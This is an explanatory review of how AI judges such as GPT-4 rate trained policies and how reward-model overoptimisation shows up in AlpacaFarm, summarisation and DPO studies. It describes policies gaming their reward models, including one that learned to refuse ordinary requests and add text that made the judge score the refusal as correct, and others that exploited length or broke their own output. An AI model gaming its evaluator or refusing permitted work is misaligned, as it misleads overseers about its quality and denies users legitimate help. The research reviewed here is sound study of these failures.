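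Rerunning an old GPT-3.5 comparison exactly requires the same dated version of the model, because other GPT-3.5 versions could behave quite differently. With the same prompt, the March 2023 version scored 40.5% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs and the June version 30.6%. On another set, where the instruction deliberately asked for an unhelpful answer, the March version chose correctly 84.7% of the time and the June version 20.3%. OpenAI eventually retires dated versions, so a 2023 comparison probably cannot be rerun exactly. If the researchers kept the transcripts, a current judge or human readers can compare them again. If they also kept each verdict and the order of the answers, anyone can calculate how much of the original result came from position.

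## The same policies judged by people, by a mixed panel and by GPT-4 in AlpacaFarm

A judge that agrees with people on single comparisons can still be misleading about the effect of training. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) trained the same starting model on preferences from crowdworkers, from a mixed panel of language models, and from GPT-4 alone. With the crowdworkers and the panel, the win rate rose and then fell as optimisation raised the reward model's score. When GPT-4 supplied the training preferences and also judged the outputs, the win rate kept rising, although GPT-4 agreed with people at least as often as the panel did.

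### The policies and the human judges

Dubois and colleagues started with LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with no chat training, and fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with example answers written by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The resulting SFT policy generated two answers to each of 10,000 further instructions, and a judge picked the better answer in each pair. They then trained a reward model on those choices.

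Three methods then optimised the policy against the reward model: PPO, best-of-n with n as high as 1,024, and expert iteration. Expert iteration collects best-of-n answers to new instructions and fine-tunes the SFT policy on them, so the policy learns to give similar answers in one try. Dubois and colleagues also tried DPO, which matched PPO in simulation, and three other methods that did no better than the SFT policy.

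Each policy answered 805 instructions, and a judge compared every answer with one from text-davinci-003. The human judges were 16 crowdworkers, chosen from 34 candidates because they agreed with the researchers on more than 70% of a set of test questions. Evaluating one policy cost $242, which at 25 cents a pair plus fees pays for about one verdict per instruction. Individual judges' tastes and mistakes therefore affect the human win rates a good deal.

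### The panel and the GPT-4 judge

The panel had 13 simulated annotators. Five ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and four on text-davinci-003, which was also the reference model. Their prompts, output formats and numbers of worked examples differed. One GPT-4 annotator was told to prefer long answers and another to prefer short ones. The two answers were shown in random order and the verdicts were sampled at temperature 1, so verdicts could vary within the panel much as they do within a pool of human workers.

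ChatGPT was the hardest of the three models to use. It often replied that neither answer was better and that the choice depended on personal preference, even when prompted to pick one. Dubois and colleagues found two remedies. One was to lower the probability of words such as "Neither" and "Both" and raise that of the expected verdicts, though this could cause problems when the model was supposed to reason first. The other was to request structured output with a short explanation and a true-or-false field for whether the first answer was better. Both remedies produce a readable verdict, but it may be little more than a guess when GPT-3.5 can't distinguish the two answers.

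Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaEval*, an evaluation tool that grew out of AlpacaFarm, measured how well different judges predicted the majority vote of several crowdworkers on about 650 pairs. ChatGPT with a simple prompt was right on 57.3% of pairs, which was worse than always picking the longer answer (62.2%). A single crowdworker was right on 65.7%, and a GPT-4 prompt from AlpacaFarm on 66.4%.

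In the original experiment, the full panel agreed with the human majority on 65% of pairs, about the same as a single crowdworker (66%). The best single GPT-4 prompts reached 68%. A thousand verdicts cost $12 from the panel and $300 from people.

For training, Dubois and colleagues added noise to the panel's verdicts by reversing 25% of them at random. In practice, they replaced half the verdicts with coin flips, half of which come out right by luck. If the panel would prefer an answer with probability p, the noisy label prefers it with probability

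0.25 + 0.5p

A 70% preference becomes a 60% preference. The favoured answer stays the same, but the reward model learns from a weaker signal. The panel's evaluation verdicts had no added noise.

The GPT-4 judge used one prompt at temperature zero, for both training and evaluation, with no added noise.

### How the win rate changed with optimisation

Dubois and colleagues plotted each policy's win rate against its average reward-model score. With human preferences, the win rates of PPO and best-of-n rose to a peak and then declined as the score rose, while that of expert iteration levelled off. PPO peaked after 40 to 80 of 390 steps, and best-of-n did best with an n of about 16. The pattern was the same with the mixed panel.

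With GPT-4 in both roles, all three methods kept improving. Best-of-1024 did far better than PPO, the opposite of the result with people. A team that used this setup to plan training on human preferences would have optimised for much too long and probably chosen the wrong method.

In the human experiment, people compared PPO checkpoints with text-davinci-003 and liked the late checkpoints less than the early ones, so a preference for the less-optimised policy was correct. The GPT-4 experiment showed no such drop. GPT-4 may have failed to notice that the late policies were worse, or its preferences may have trained a better reward model, so that the late policies really were better. The main experiment can't separate these explanations because it changed the training labels and the evaluator together.

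### The explanation from annotator variance

Dubois and colleagues favour the second reason, suggesting that people's inconsistency degrades the reward model and so gives the policy more mistakes to exploit. They measured inconsistency by taking several verdicts on the same pair from one source and checking how often a single verdict differed from the majority of three others. They call this the variance, although it is an error rate.

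The conversion in the last column below assumes that every verdict has the same chance e of differing from the source's usual choice. The majority of three verdicts then differs from that choice with probability m = 3e² − 2e³, and the variance is e(1 − m) + (1 − e)m.

| Source of verdicts | Variance | Implied chance of an unusual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | 27% |
| Panel, as used for evaluation | 0.26 | 20% |
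| Panel with 25% of labels flipped, as used for training | 0.43 | 35% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | 8% |

The real chance surely varies from pair to pair, but the conversion fits the panel well. If 20% of labels are already unusual, flipping a quarter of all labels should raise that share to 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 35%, which matches the share implied by the measured variance. The noisy panel was therefore somewhat less consistent than people, and GPT-4 was far more consistent than people.

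GPT-4's advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest. *AlpacaEval* later reported a variance of 19.3% for AlpacaFarm's best GPT-4 prompt, against 34.3% for people. At temperature zero, most of GPT-4's variance presumably comes from changing the order of the answers, or the order of the pairs it judged in one batch. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) had a variance of 34.1%, almost the same as people's, but much of its inconsistency probably came from sensitivity to answer order, whereas crowdworkers differ in what they like.

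Another experiment in the paper provides better evidence for the explanation than the variances do. Dubois and colleagues trained reward models on four sets of labels and used each model for best-of-n sampling, with n up to 1,024.

| Training labels | Evaluator | Win rate as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Keeps rising |
| GPT-4, 25% flipped | GPT-4 | Seems to rise and then fall |
| Panel | Panel | Keeps rising |
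| Panel, 25% flipped | Panel | Rises, then falls most clearly |

The two rows in each pair have the same evaluator and differ only in how noisy the training labels are. Noise causes the decline under either evaluator. GPT-4 could apparently detect an overoptimised policy, so the steady rise in the main experiment was probably due mostly to the cleaner training labels used there. The variety of the panel mattered less, since a panel without flipped labels produced no decline.

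The simulated panel resembles people partly by design. Dubois and colleagues tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels, and picked 25% because it was the smallest share that produced overoptimisation. In the simulation, random noise at roughly the human level is enough to cause a decline, but human errors aren't random flips. If crowdworkers consistently favour confident or elaborate answers, a reward model will learn that preference however many labels it gets.

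Overoptimisation can also occur without noisy labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* repeated the experiment with AlpacaFarm's instructions and a much smaller policy of 1.4 billion parameters. AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, replaced people in labelling the training pairs and scoring the final outputs. Overoptimisation occurred both with clean labels and with 25% of them flipped. Training five reward models and penalising answers on which they disagreed improved the final best-of-n score by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. Noise made the problem worse, but a small reward model can also fail because it is too simple to capture the preferences it learns from. In the 2023 experiment, the reward model was the same size as the policy, which may be why clean labels were enough to prevent a visible decline.

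### Where people and the panel disagreed

The table gives the win rates that Dubois and colleagues found for the main policies against text-davinci-003. Most have a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points.

| Policy | Win rate from people | Win rate from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69.8% | 79.0% |
| PPO* | 55.1% | 46.8% |
| ChatGPT | 52.9% | 61.4% |
| Best-of-n* | 50.7% | 45.0% |
| Expert iteration* | 45.7% | 41.9% |
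| SFT on 10,000 examples | 44.3% | 36.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 examples | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 6.5% | 11.3% |

In the rows with an asterisk, the panel judged policies trained on its own preferences, while people judged policies trained on human preferences. In the other rows, the judges evaluated the same model.

The two rankings are very similar, with a rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 would mean identical order. But the policies range from an untrained model, which almost always loses, to GPT-4, which usually wins, and most judges would rank those two correctly. Dubois and colleagues point out two reversals between policies that are closer together.

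People gave the policy with less training, SFT on 10,000 examples, a higher win rate than SFT on 52,000 (44.3% against 40.7%), while the panel gave it a lower one (36.7% against 39.2%). Chance could explain either difference. If the samples are treated as independent, a difference between two of these win rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the human gap is 1.5 standard errors and the panel's is about one.

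The other reversal is larger. The panel put ChatGPT 14.6 points above PPO, whereas people put PPO 2.2 points above ChatGPT. The human gap is again within sampling error, so people may have had no real preference, but the panel's gap is about six standard errors. Part of the reversal must come from the PPO policies, which differed between the two columns. But the judges also disagreed about ChatGPT, whose answers were the same in both columns. The panel gave it 8.5 points more than people did, which is too large a difference to be chance. Dubois and colleagues found that simulated annotators tend to prefer the outputs of their own underlying model, and nine of the panel's 13 ran on ChatGPT or GPT-4. Since the other four ran on text-davinci-003, which wrote the competing answers, it is hard to say how much this self-preference changed the result.

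ChatGPT was also at a disadvantage because its prompt limited its answers to 1,000 characters. PPO had lengthened the human-trained policy's answers from an average of 278 characters to 683 after 40 steps, while ChatGPT's averaged 333.

On the *AlpacaEval* leaderboard, a GPT-4 judge gave the human-trained PPO policy a win rate of 41.2% against text-davinci-003, whereas people had given it 55.1%. This can't be counted as a third reversal, because the later benchmark regenerated text-davinci-003's answers without the old limit of 300 tokens. PPO was therefore facing longer answers, and we can't tell from the two win rates how much of the drop came from changing the judge.

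### Human verdicts on policies trained in simulation

One test in the AlpacaFarm paper varies the judge used for training but keeps people as the evaluators. Dubois and colleagues took their best PPO policy trained on the noisy panel's preferences, from step 40, and a matched policy trained on GPT-4's preferences, from step 30. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's outputs with those of text-davinci-003.

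| Policy | Win rate from people |
|---|---|
| PPO trained on human preferences | 55% |
| Best-of-16 with human preferences | 51% |
| PPO trained on GPT-4 preferences | 50% |
| SFT starting point | 44% |
| PPO trained on panel preferences | 43% |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a difference of less than 5 points could easily be chance. Training on the panel's preferences therefore made no detectable difference to the human-judged win rate. Training on GPT-4's preferences improved it by 6 points, which is just large enough to be convincing. The 5-point advantage of training on human preferences over training on GPT-4's is borderline. The standard errors account only for the sampling of prompts, and another training run with the same labels could give a win rate a few points different.

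The panel scored its own PPO policy at 46.8% and the SFT starting point at 36.7%, a gain of 10 points. Assuming this was the same PPO checkpoint that people judged, the panel found a large improvement where people found none. The difference is more than three standard errors. The panel favoured the more optimised policy because that policy had been trained to score well with the panel.

One of the paper's examples suggests what such learning can look like. Asked who made Berlin, the SFT policy replied that the German people did, which is unhelpful but harmless. The panel-trained policy wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium". The human-trained policy's answer was better, but it wrongly called Otto von Bismarck the city's mayor. Crowdworkers often reward style over accuracy too, so even the 55% win rate doesn't show that PPO made the answers more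 truthful.

The 50% for the GPT-4-trained policy supports the idea that GPT-4's cleaner labels helped. But people judged only the checkpoint from step 30. The GPT-4 experiment's most surprising result was that much heavier optimisation kept helping, and no crowdworker judged those later policies. GPT-4 also didn't judge the human-trained checkpoints from before and after the peak. If its win rates fell where the human ones did, GPT-4 would be a sound evaluator of overoptimised policies, regardless of how good its labels are for training. The human verdicts on 22 models are public, so most of the expensive work for this check is already done.

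### Why agreement on single pairs is not enough

An agreement rate is an average over a particular set of pairs, so it doesn't show how the judge's mistakes change from one checkpoint to the next, which affects the shape of a training curve. If a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes at every checkpoint, the curve will be flatter than the true one but will rise and fall in the right places. The curve becomes misleading when training makes some mistakes more common.

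Suppose people would give an early checkpoint a win rate of 55% against the reference and a late one 50%. A judge agrees with people on 65% of pairs at both checkpoints. At the early checkpoint, its mistakes are even-handed, so it reports

0.55 × 0.65 + 0.45 × 0.35 = 51.5%

By the late checkpoint, the policy has picked up a style that the judge likes. The judge now recognises 75% of its real wins but only 55% of its real losses, and so reports

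0.50 × 0.75 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 60%

The true win rate fell by 5 points while the measured one rose by 8.5, yet agreement stayed at 65% throughout. Checking a judge against human labels from the start of training would not reveal the problem. Lee and colleagues' proposed correction therefore needs human verdicts on pairs from several checkpoints, including late ones.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the same weakness in agreement scores when choosing a judge to train against. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, in place of people. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores, used each small judge to train policies, then had both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b score the checkpoints. The 2023 curves lacked this separation of training judge and evaluator. Agreement here is Krippendorff's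 alpha, which corrects for chance, multiplied by 100.

| Small judge used for training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answers directly | 87.8 | Rise, then fall sharply |
| 14B, answers directly with a rubric for each prompt | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasons first, trained by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
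| 4B, reasons first, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasons first, also trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

The small judges' scores rose close to the maximum in every case. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that collapsed, and one of the two judges that avoided a collapse had among the lowest agreement. The middle column alone was therefore a poor guide to what the curve would look like.

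Even the two rising curves were misleading. Scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, so Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from one of the late policies, based on Llama 3.1 8B. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. GPT-4.1, which was not used in training, preferred this policy's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Adding a warning about this tactic to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not help.

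## Summaries judged by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as training continues

AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers liked late PPO checkpoints less than early ones, a pattern that OpenAI researchers had already described with a formula in 2022. Two 2024 studies found a similar decline in models that summarise Reddit posts, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges instead of people. In the worst cases, the overoptimised policies were plainly broken. The milder declines are probably real too, but the evidence for them comes from a single judge, and the best check of such a judge against people covers only three comparisons.

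### The 2022 scaling laws

Measuring precisely how quality rises and falls takes more human labels than most researchers can afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised policies against them with PPO or best-of-n. The gold model scored the policies' answers. Its score defined true quality in this experiment, so they could measure quality cheaply at every stage.

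They wrote quality as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

- under PPO, R(d) = d(α − β log d)
- under best-of-n, R(d) = d(α − βd)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β (not the KL penalty coefficient here) sets how soon the gains turn into losses. Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trying different shapes on their data. They chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it accurately predicted the gold scores up to n = 60,000.

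Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.5. Under PPO, the slope of the curve is α − β − β log d. It is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), which is about 2.72 here.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.20 |
| 2.72 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 4.15 | 17 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 55 | 0 |

A judge is right to prefer the policy at d = 1.5 to the one at d = 6. If these scores were on the Bradley–Terry scale, the policy at d = 1.5 would win 64% of comparisons between the two. But it is worse than every policy between d = 1.5 and d = 4.15, so a judge that always favoured the less-optimised policy would often be wrong.

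With the same constants, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 1 (n ≈ 6) and returns to zero at d = 2 (n ≈ 147). In practice, the constants differ between the two methods, and PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods have optimised a policy.

The reward model largely determines where the peak lies. Under PPO, α was about the same for reward models of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as they grew. If β fell from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example, the peak would move to d = 4.48. The more optimised policy, at d = 6, would then score higher than the one at d = 1.5 (1.70 against 1.26). Policy size mattered much less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimised against the same reward model, peaked at almost the same KL.

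Random noise in a reward model's scores cannot by itself explain the decline. If the score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, true quality rises by half a point on average for each extra point of score, so it never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, where patterns such as a link between length and quality may no longer hold.

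Collecting new labels during training should delay the decline. If a team covers the distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each one, the predicted gain rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances add up. In the first example, four stages of 1.5 would gain 4.8, while a single run to d = 6 would gain 0.62. Gao and colleagues derived this from the formula rather than testing it, and they expect it to fail when the stages are very short. A large KL divergence alone does not prove overoptimisation.

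In this setup, a larger KL penalty and a shorter training run both produced a less-optimised policy, with much the same effect on the gold score. Policies at the same KL had about the same gold score with or without the penalty, although this may depend on the training settings.

The gold model was only a substitute for people. A policy can learn to score well with such a model in ways that people would dislike. The experiment could not detect this, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work.

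### PPO summaries judged by GPT-3.5

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, repeated an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They used open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size and each of four random seeds, they trained an SFT policy on human summaries, a reward model on about 93,000 human preferences, and a PPO policy on a million sampled summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared the final policies' summaries with human ones, presented in random order.

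Before training the policies, they checked how often each reward model preferred the same summary as GPT-3.5.

| Reward model | Agreement with human labels | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8% | about 40% |
| 2.8B | 66.9% | 72.6% |
| 6.9B | 68.9% | 76.7% |

The 1B reward model's 40% agreement with GPT-3.5 is odd, because two judges with unrelated preferences would agree half the time. The model and GPT-3.5 must have tended to prefer opposite summaries. Huang and colleagues conclude that the 1B model had learned preferences that differ from GPT-3.5's, but it matched the human labels nearly as often as the 2.8B model did. If both GPT-3.5 agreement figures are right, the two reward models must disagree with each other on about a third of pairs or more. That is possible, but so is a measurement error.

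The larger reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 more often than with the human labels, even though they were trained on human labels. This may be because individual people are inconsistent, and GPT-3.5 and the reward models come closer to what most people prefer. Or both may favour the same superficial features, as GPT-3.5 and AlpacaFarm's reward models seemed to on LLMBar.

GPT-3.5's win rates for the PPO policies rose with model size, and it preferred the best 6.9B policy's summaries to the human ones nearly 80% of the time. In two of the 1B runs, KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Yet both runs scored higher than the others on the training objective, reward minus the KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, a KL of 85 subtracts 4.25 points, about two and a half times the standard deviation of the 1B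 reward model's scores on the validation summaries. The reward model must have scored the bad summaries very highly to offset this.

These policies had learned to write whole sentences without spaces between the words. Any human reader would reject such summaries, so GPT-3.5 was correct to rate them poorly. This is about as clear a case of real damage as a judge could be given. However, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge only the final checkpoints, so the comparison is between training runs.

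One sample summary, from a 1B PPO policy, has an error that is easier to miss. In the original post, a mother wakes the poster with a loud television, and the poster takes revenge by playing music that shakes the walls. The summary blamed the mother for the shaking walls and left out the revenge. The 6.9B reward model scored it 1.33, almost the same as the human summary (1.34) and far above the SFT policy's summary (−3.99). A judge could catch the mistake because it has the post, but only by checking who did what.

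The PPO summaries were also longer than the SFT ones, and their win rate under GPT-3.5 rose with length. PPO still beat SFT when Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length relative to the human one, so length was not its only advantage. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation during training made the summaries shorter and lowered the win rate, but at any given length the policies did about as well as before. GPT-3.5 may be biased towards longer summaries, or the longer summaries may have been better.

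The judging prompt may have encouraged longer summaries. Huang and colleagues adapted it from the one in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which described a good summary as precise and concise. Their version dropped that description and told GPT-3.5 to judge accuracy, coverage and coherence, though it kept a warning against unimportant details. A longer summary can easily cover more, but a 53-token limit restricted padding.

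### DPO and two relatives judged by GPT-4

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, so one might expect it to avoid overoptimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does not. They trained Pythia models of the same three sizes on the same kind of Reddit preferences, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three methods work on the margin

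m = β log( π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x) )

where y₁ is the summary that people preferred, y₂ is the one they rejected, and β is again the KL penalty coefficient. The margin measures how far training has raised the preferred summary's probability relative to the rejected one's. The methods differ in the loss that they minimise.

| Method | Loss | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|
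| DPO | log(1 + exp(−m)) | Always pushes it higher, though less and less |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | Pushes it up to 1, then stops |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | Pushes it towards 1 from either side |

Rafailov and colleagues ran each method at each size with seven values of β, for a total of 63 combinations. They trained each combination for one pass through 92,000 preference pairs and saved four checkpoints along the way. An April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo compared each policy's summaries with human ones on 256 posts, in random order.

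Win rates generally rose with KL at first and then fell. When the KL penalty was weak, most runs did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL continued to grow. The 1B models reached the highest KL and began to decline almost immediately. IPO was the most resistant of the three methods, with little or no decline at 6.9B. It is also the only one that pulls the margin back when the margin overshoots its target. DPO and SLiC showed the same rise and fall when Rafailov and colleagues trained a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on dialogue.

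A win rate from 256 posts has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a small dip in one run could be chance. But the best checkpoint came at the same early point in most runs, which chance is unlikely to explain. A quirk of the judge is harder to rule out, because GPT-4 Turbo judged every comparison.

Rafailov and colleagues also fitted the 2022 formula for PPO to their results, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold score. Its errors were half as large as those of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic curve in d fitted about as well. The results therefore support the finding that the win rate rises and then falls, but they don't favour that particular equation. The formula also lets quality fall without limit, whereas a win rate cannot fall below zero.

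The 1B models probably declined early because they had learned people's preferences less well. In the PPO reproduction the reward models came in the same sizes as the policies, and a DPO policy is in effect its own reward model. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that policy size hardly affects the peak, but they kept the same reward model when they changed the policy, so the two results need not conflict.

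### Why DPO can get worse without a reward model

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the preferred and rejected summaries, so it stays the same if training halves the probability of both. The freed probability must go to other summaries, which nobody has rated.

Rafailov and colleagues illustrate the problem with three possible replies. Suppose one person prefers the first to the second, another person prefers the second to the first, and nobody has rated the third. If the first two were equally likely before training, the loss is lowest whenever they remain equally likely. This is true of probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and also of 1%, 1% and 98%. The policy can therefore give the unrated reply nearly every time without increasing the loss.

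In a small artificial task where the probability of every possible sequence could be calculated, all three methods moved much of the probability to sequences that were missing from the preference data. With language models, the probability of the preferred summaries also tends to fall during training. The win rate rose at first as this probability fell, and declined only when the probability fell further.

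The usual training statistics (the loss and the share of preference pairs that the policy ranked correctly) did not track the win rate among models of the same size. This fits Zhang and Ranganath's proof that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher win rate. Choosing a checkpoint therefore requires judging the outputs, which makes any bias in the judge more harmful.

Padding was only part of the problem. Rafailov and colleagues trained some of the 2.8B models with an added penalty on length. The penalty changed the win rates at different levels of KL, but they still rose and then fell as KL increased, and this pattern may have become worse. The researchers also measured how much of the policy's implicit reward, the log-probability ratio that DPO adjusts, length alone could predict. Length predicted more of it in the 1B models than in the larger ones, and more when the KL penalty was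 strong. They hypothesise that a model relies on the simplest features of the data first when it has limited capacity or when the KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point.

### Equal rewards but different verdicts

In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) compared two policies that scored almost equally on a reward model. One was trained with their method, P3O, a variant of PPO that samples two replies to each prompt and learns from the difference between their rewards. The other was trained with an online version of DPO, in which the reward model labels newly sampled replies during training. The task was dialogue from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, and they used the checkpoint with the highest reward from each method.

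| Policy | Average reward | KL divergence | Average length in tokens | P3O's win rate against it, from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | −0.302 | 9.8 | 80 | – |
| DPO | −0.298 | 12.0 | 89 | 54.6% |
| PPO | −0.613 | 7.0 | 109 | 57.0% |
| SFT | −1.195 | 0 | 113 | 69.3% |

DPO won 49.5% of direct comparisons against P3O when the reward model was the judge, but only 45.4% when GPT-4 was. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO's higher KL had damaged its replies in ways the reward model did not detect. Verbosity bias cannot explain GPT-4's preference for P3O, because DPO's replies were longer.

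Chance might explain the 45.4% result, which would differ significantly from an even match only with about 450 comparisons or more. Wu and colleagues used 280 prompts for their KL and reward measurements on this dataset. KL is also a doubtful way to compare two different methods. GPT-4 preferred P3O to both PPO and SFT, which had stayed closer to the starting point, so it did not simply favour low KL. The result is weak evidence of mild overoptimisation.

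### Whether people would have seen the same decline

The two summary studies from 2024 measured quality by the judge's win rate. If GPT-4 marked down late checkpoints for something people would not mind, the result would also look like overoptimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* provides a check on this, because people and GPT-4 both judged the same policies' summaries of Reddit posts.

GPT-4 compared summaries from a PPO policy at temperature 0 with those from each of three opponents. Two were DPO and SFT policies at temperature 0.25, and the third was the same PPO policy at temperature 1, where it chooses unlikely words more often. GPT-4 used two prompts. The simple prompt asked which summary better covered the most important points, and the concise prompt also asked for precision and brevity.

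| Win rate against PPO at temperature zero | DPO | SFT | PPO at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 43% | 17% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Number of human verdicts | 272 | 122 | 199 |

People preferred DPO to PPO, but with the simple prompt GPT-4 slightly preferred PPO, apparently because it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 also preferred DPO, so *Direct Preference Optimization* uses that prompt for its main results on summaries. Judged by agreement on single pairs, the simple prompt would have looked better, because GPT-4 agreed with people on 70% of the DPO pairs with the simple prompt and 67% with the concise one. Two people agreed with each other on 65%.

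In all three comparisons, and with both prompts, GPT-4 favoured the PPO policy more than people did. The comparison with SFT is the most relevant here because SFT was the less-optimised policy. With the concise prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 79% of those pairs, and its judgments gave SFT a win rate 11 points lower than theirs. The 21% of pairs on which they disagreed must therefore consist of about 16% where GPT-4 picked PPO and the person picked SFT, and about 5% where the reverse happened. GPT-4 agreed with 91% of people's choices for PPO but only 63% of their choices for SFT.

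GPT-4 was therefore biased towards the more optimised policy here. If the same bias affected the 2024 study of DPO, quality would have declined even more by the late checkpoints than GPT-4's judgements indicated.

But the bias may not carry over. The check used a March 2023 version of GPT-4, not the later GPT-4 Turbo, and compared each policy's summaries with human ones, which differ in style from another model's. Its PPO policy also had not been overtrained, and GPT-4 Turbo might react more strongly than people to the particular faults of an overtrained policy.

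The judge's instructions could also have exaggerated the decline. Rafailov and colleagues built on the code from the original DPO paper, so they probably used its concise prompt, which favours brevity. They cite earlier work in which DPO's responses kept getting longer during training while quality stopped improving. A judge given that prompt may penalise such responses more than people would. The prompt cannot easily explain the whole decline, since the hump remained when they penalised length during training.

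Temperature could also have made the decline look larger. People preferred the PPO policy at temperature 1 to the same policy at temperature zero only 17% of the time, a bigger difference than the one between PPO and SFT. Rafailov and colleagues sampled every summary at temperature 1. If overtraining spreads probability over summaries that nobody has rated, the damage will be most visible at that setting and may be less noticeable at lower temperatures. In a dialogue experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization*, win rates judged by GPT-4 stayed fairly stable during training at several temperatures, with a slight drop late in training that the paper suggests could be overoptimisation.

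The judge's mistakes would have to change a lot to produce the decline without any loss of quality. If a policy's true win rate stayed at 50%, its measured win rate would fall by 10 points only if GPT-4 became 20 points worse at recognising the policy's wins, 20 points better at recognising its losses, or some mixture of the two. The 28-point difference in how well it recognised PPO's and SFT's wins shows that biases this large occur, although that one worked in the opposite direction.

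AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers saw a similar decline for PPO on a different task, so a real loss of quality is the best explanation for PPO. The evidence for a real loss under DPO depends more on GPT-4's judgments. People could check this directly by comparing the quarter-way and final checkpoints of the same run at the same temperature. About 200 comparisons would usually be enough to detect a 60% preference for the earlier checkpoint.

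## How much of a trained policy's win rate is length

Many judges favour longer answers, so a late checkpoint's win rate can rise partly because its answers have become longer. In the best-known test of this, a policy rewarded only for the length of its answers gained about as much in win rate as one trained with a learned reward model. But some kinds of extra text did not raise the win rate under the same judge, so length was not the only thing that affected its choices.

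### PPO with length as the only reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained LLaMA 7B models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has 19,600 comparisons in which people chose between long answers to open-ended questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, and the one with more upvotes counts as better. For RLCD, a model wrote 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies, with one prompt steering it towards a helpful reply and another towards an unhelpful one.

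The judge was AlpacaFarm's simulated panel, here with 12 annotators running on the March 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and on text-davinci-003. It compared each policy with its SFT starting point on 500 new prompts.

In some runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with

1 − |length / L − 1|

which depends only on the number of tokens and is highest when the answer reaches a target length L. The targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They ran this with and without the usual KL penalty. As a simpler comparison, they also drew eight answers from the SFT model and kept the longest. The table gives win rates against SFT, with the average length in tokens in brackets.

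| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 50% (100) | 50% (203) | 50% (59) |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The margin of error is about 4 points, so the learned reward had no detectable advantage over the length reward on any of the three datasets.

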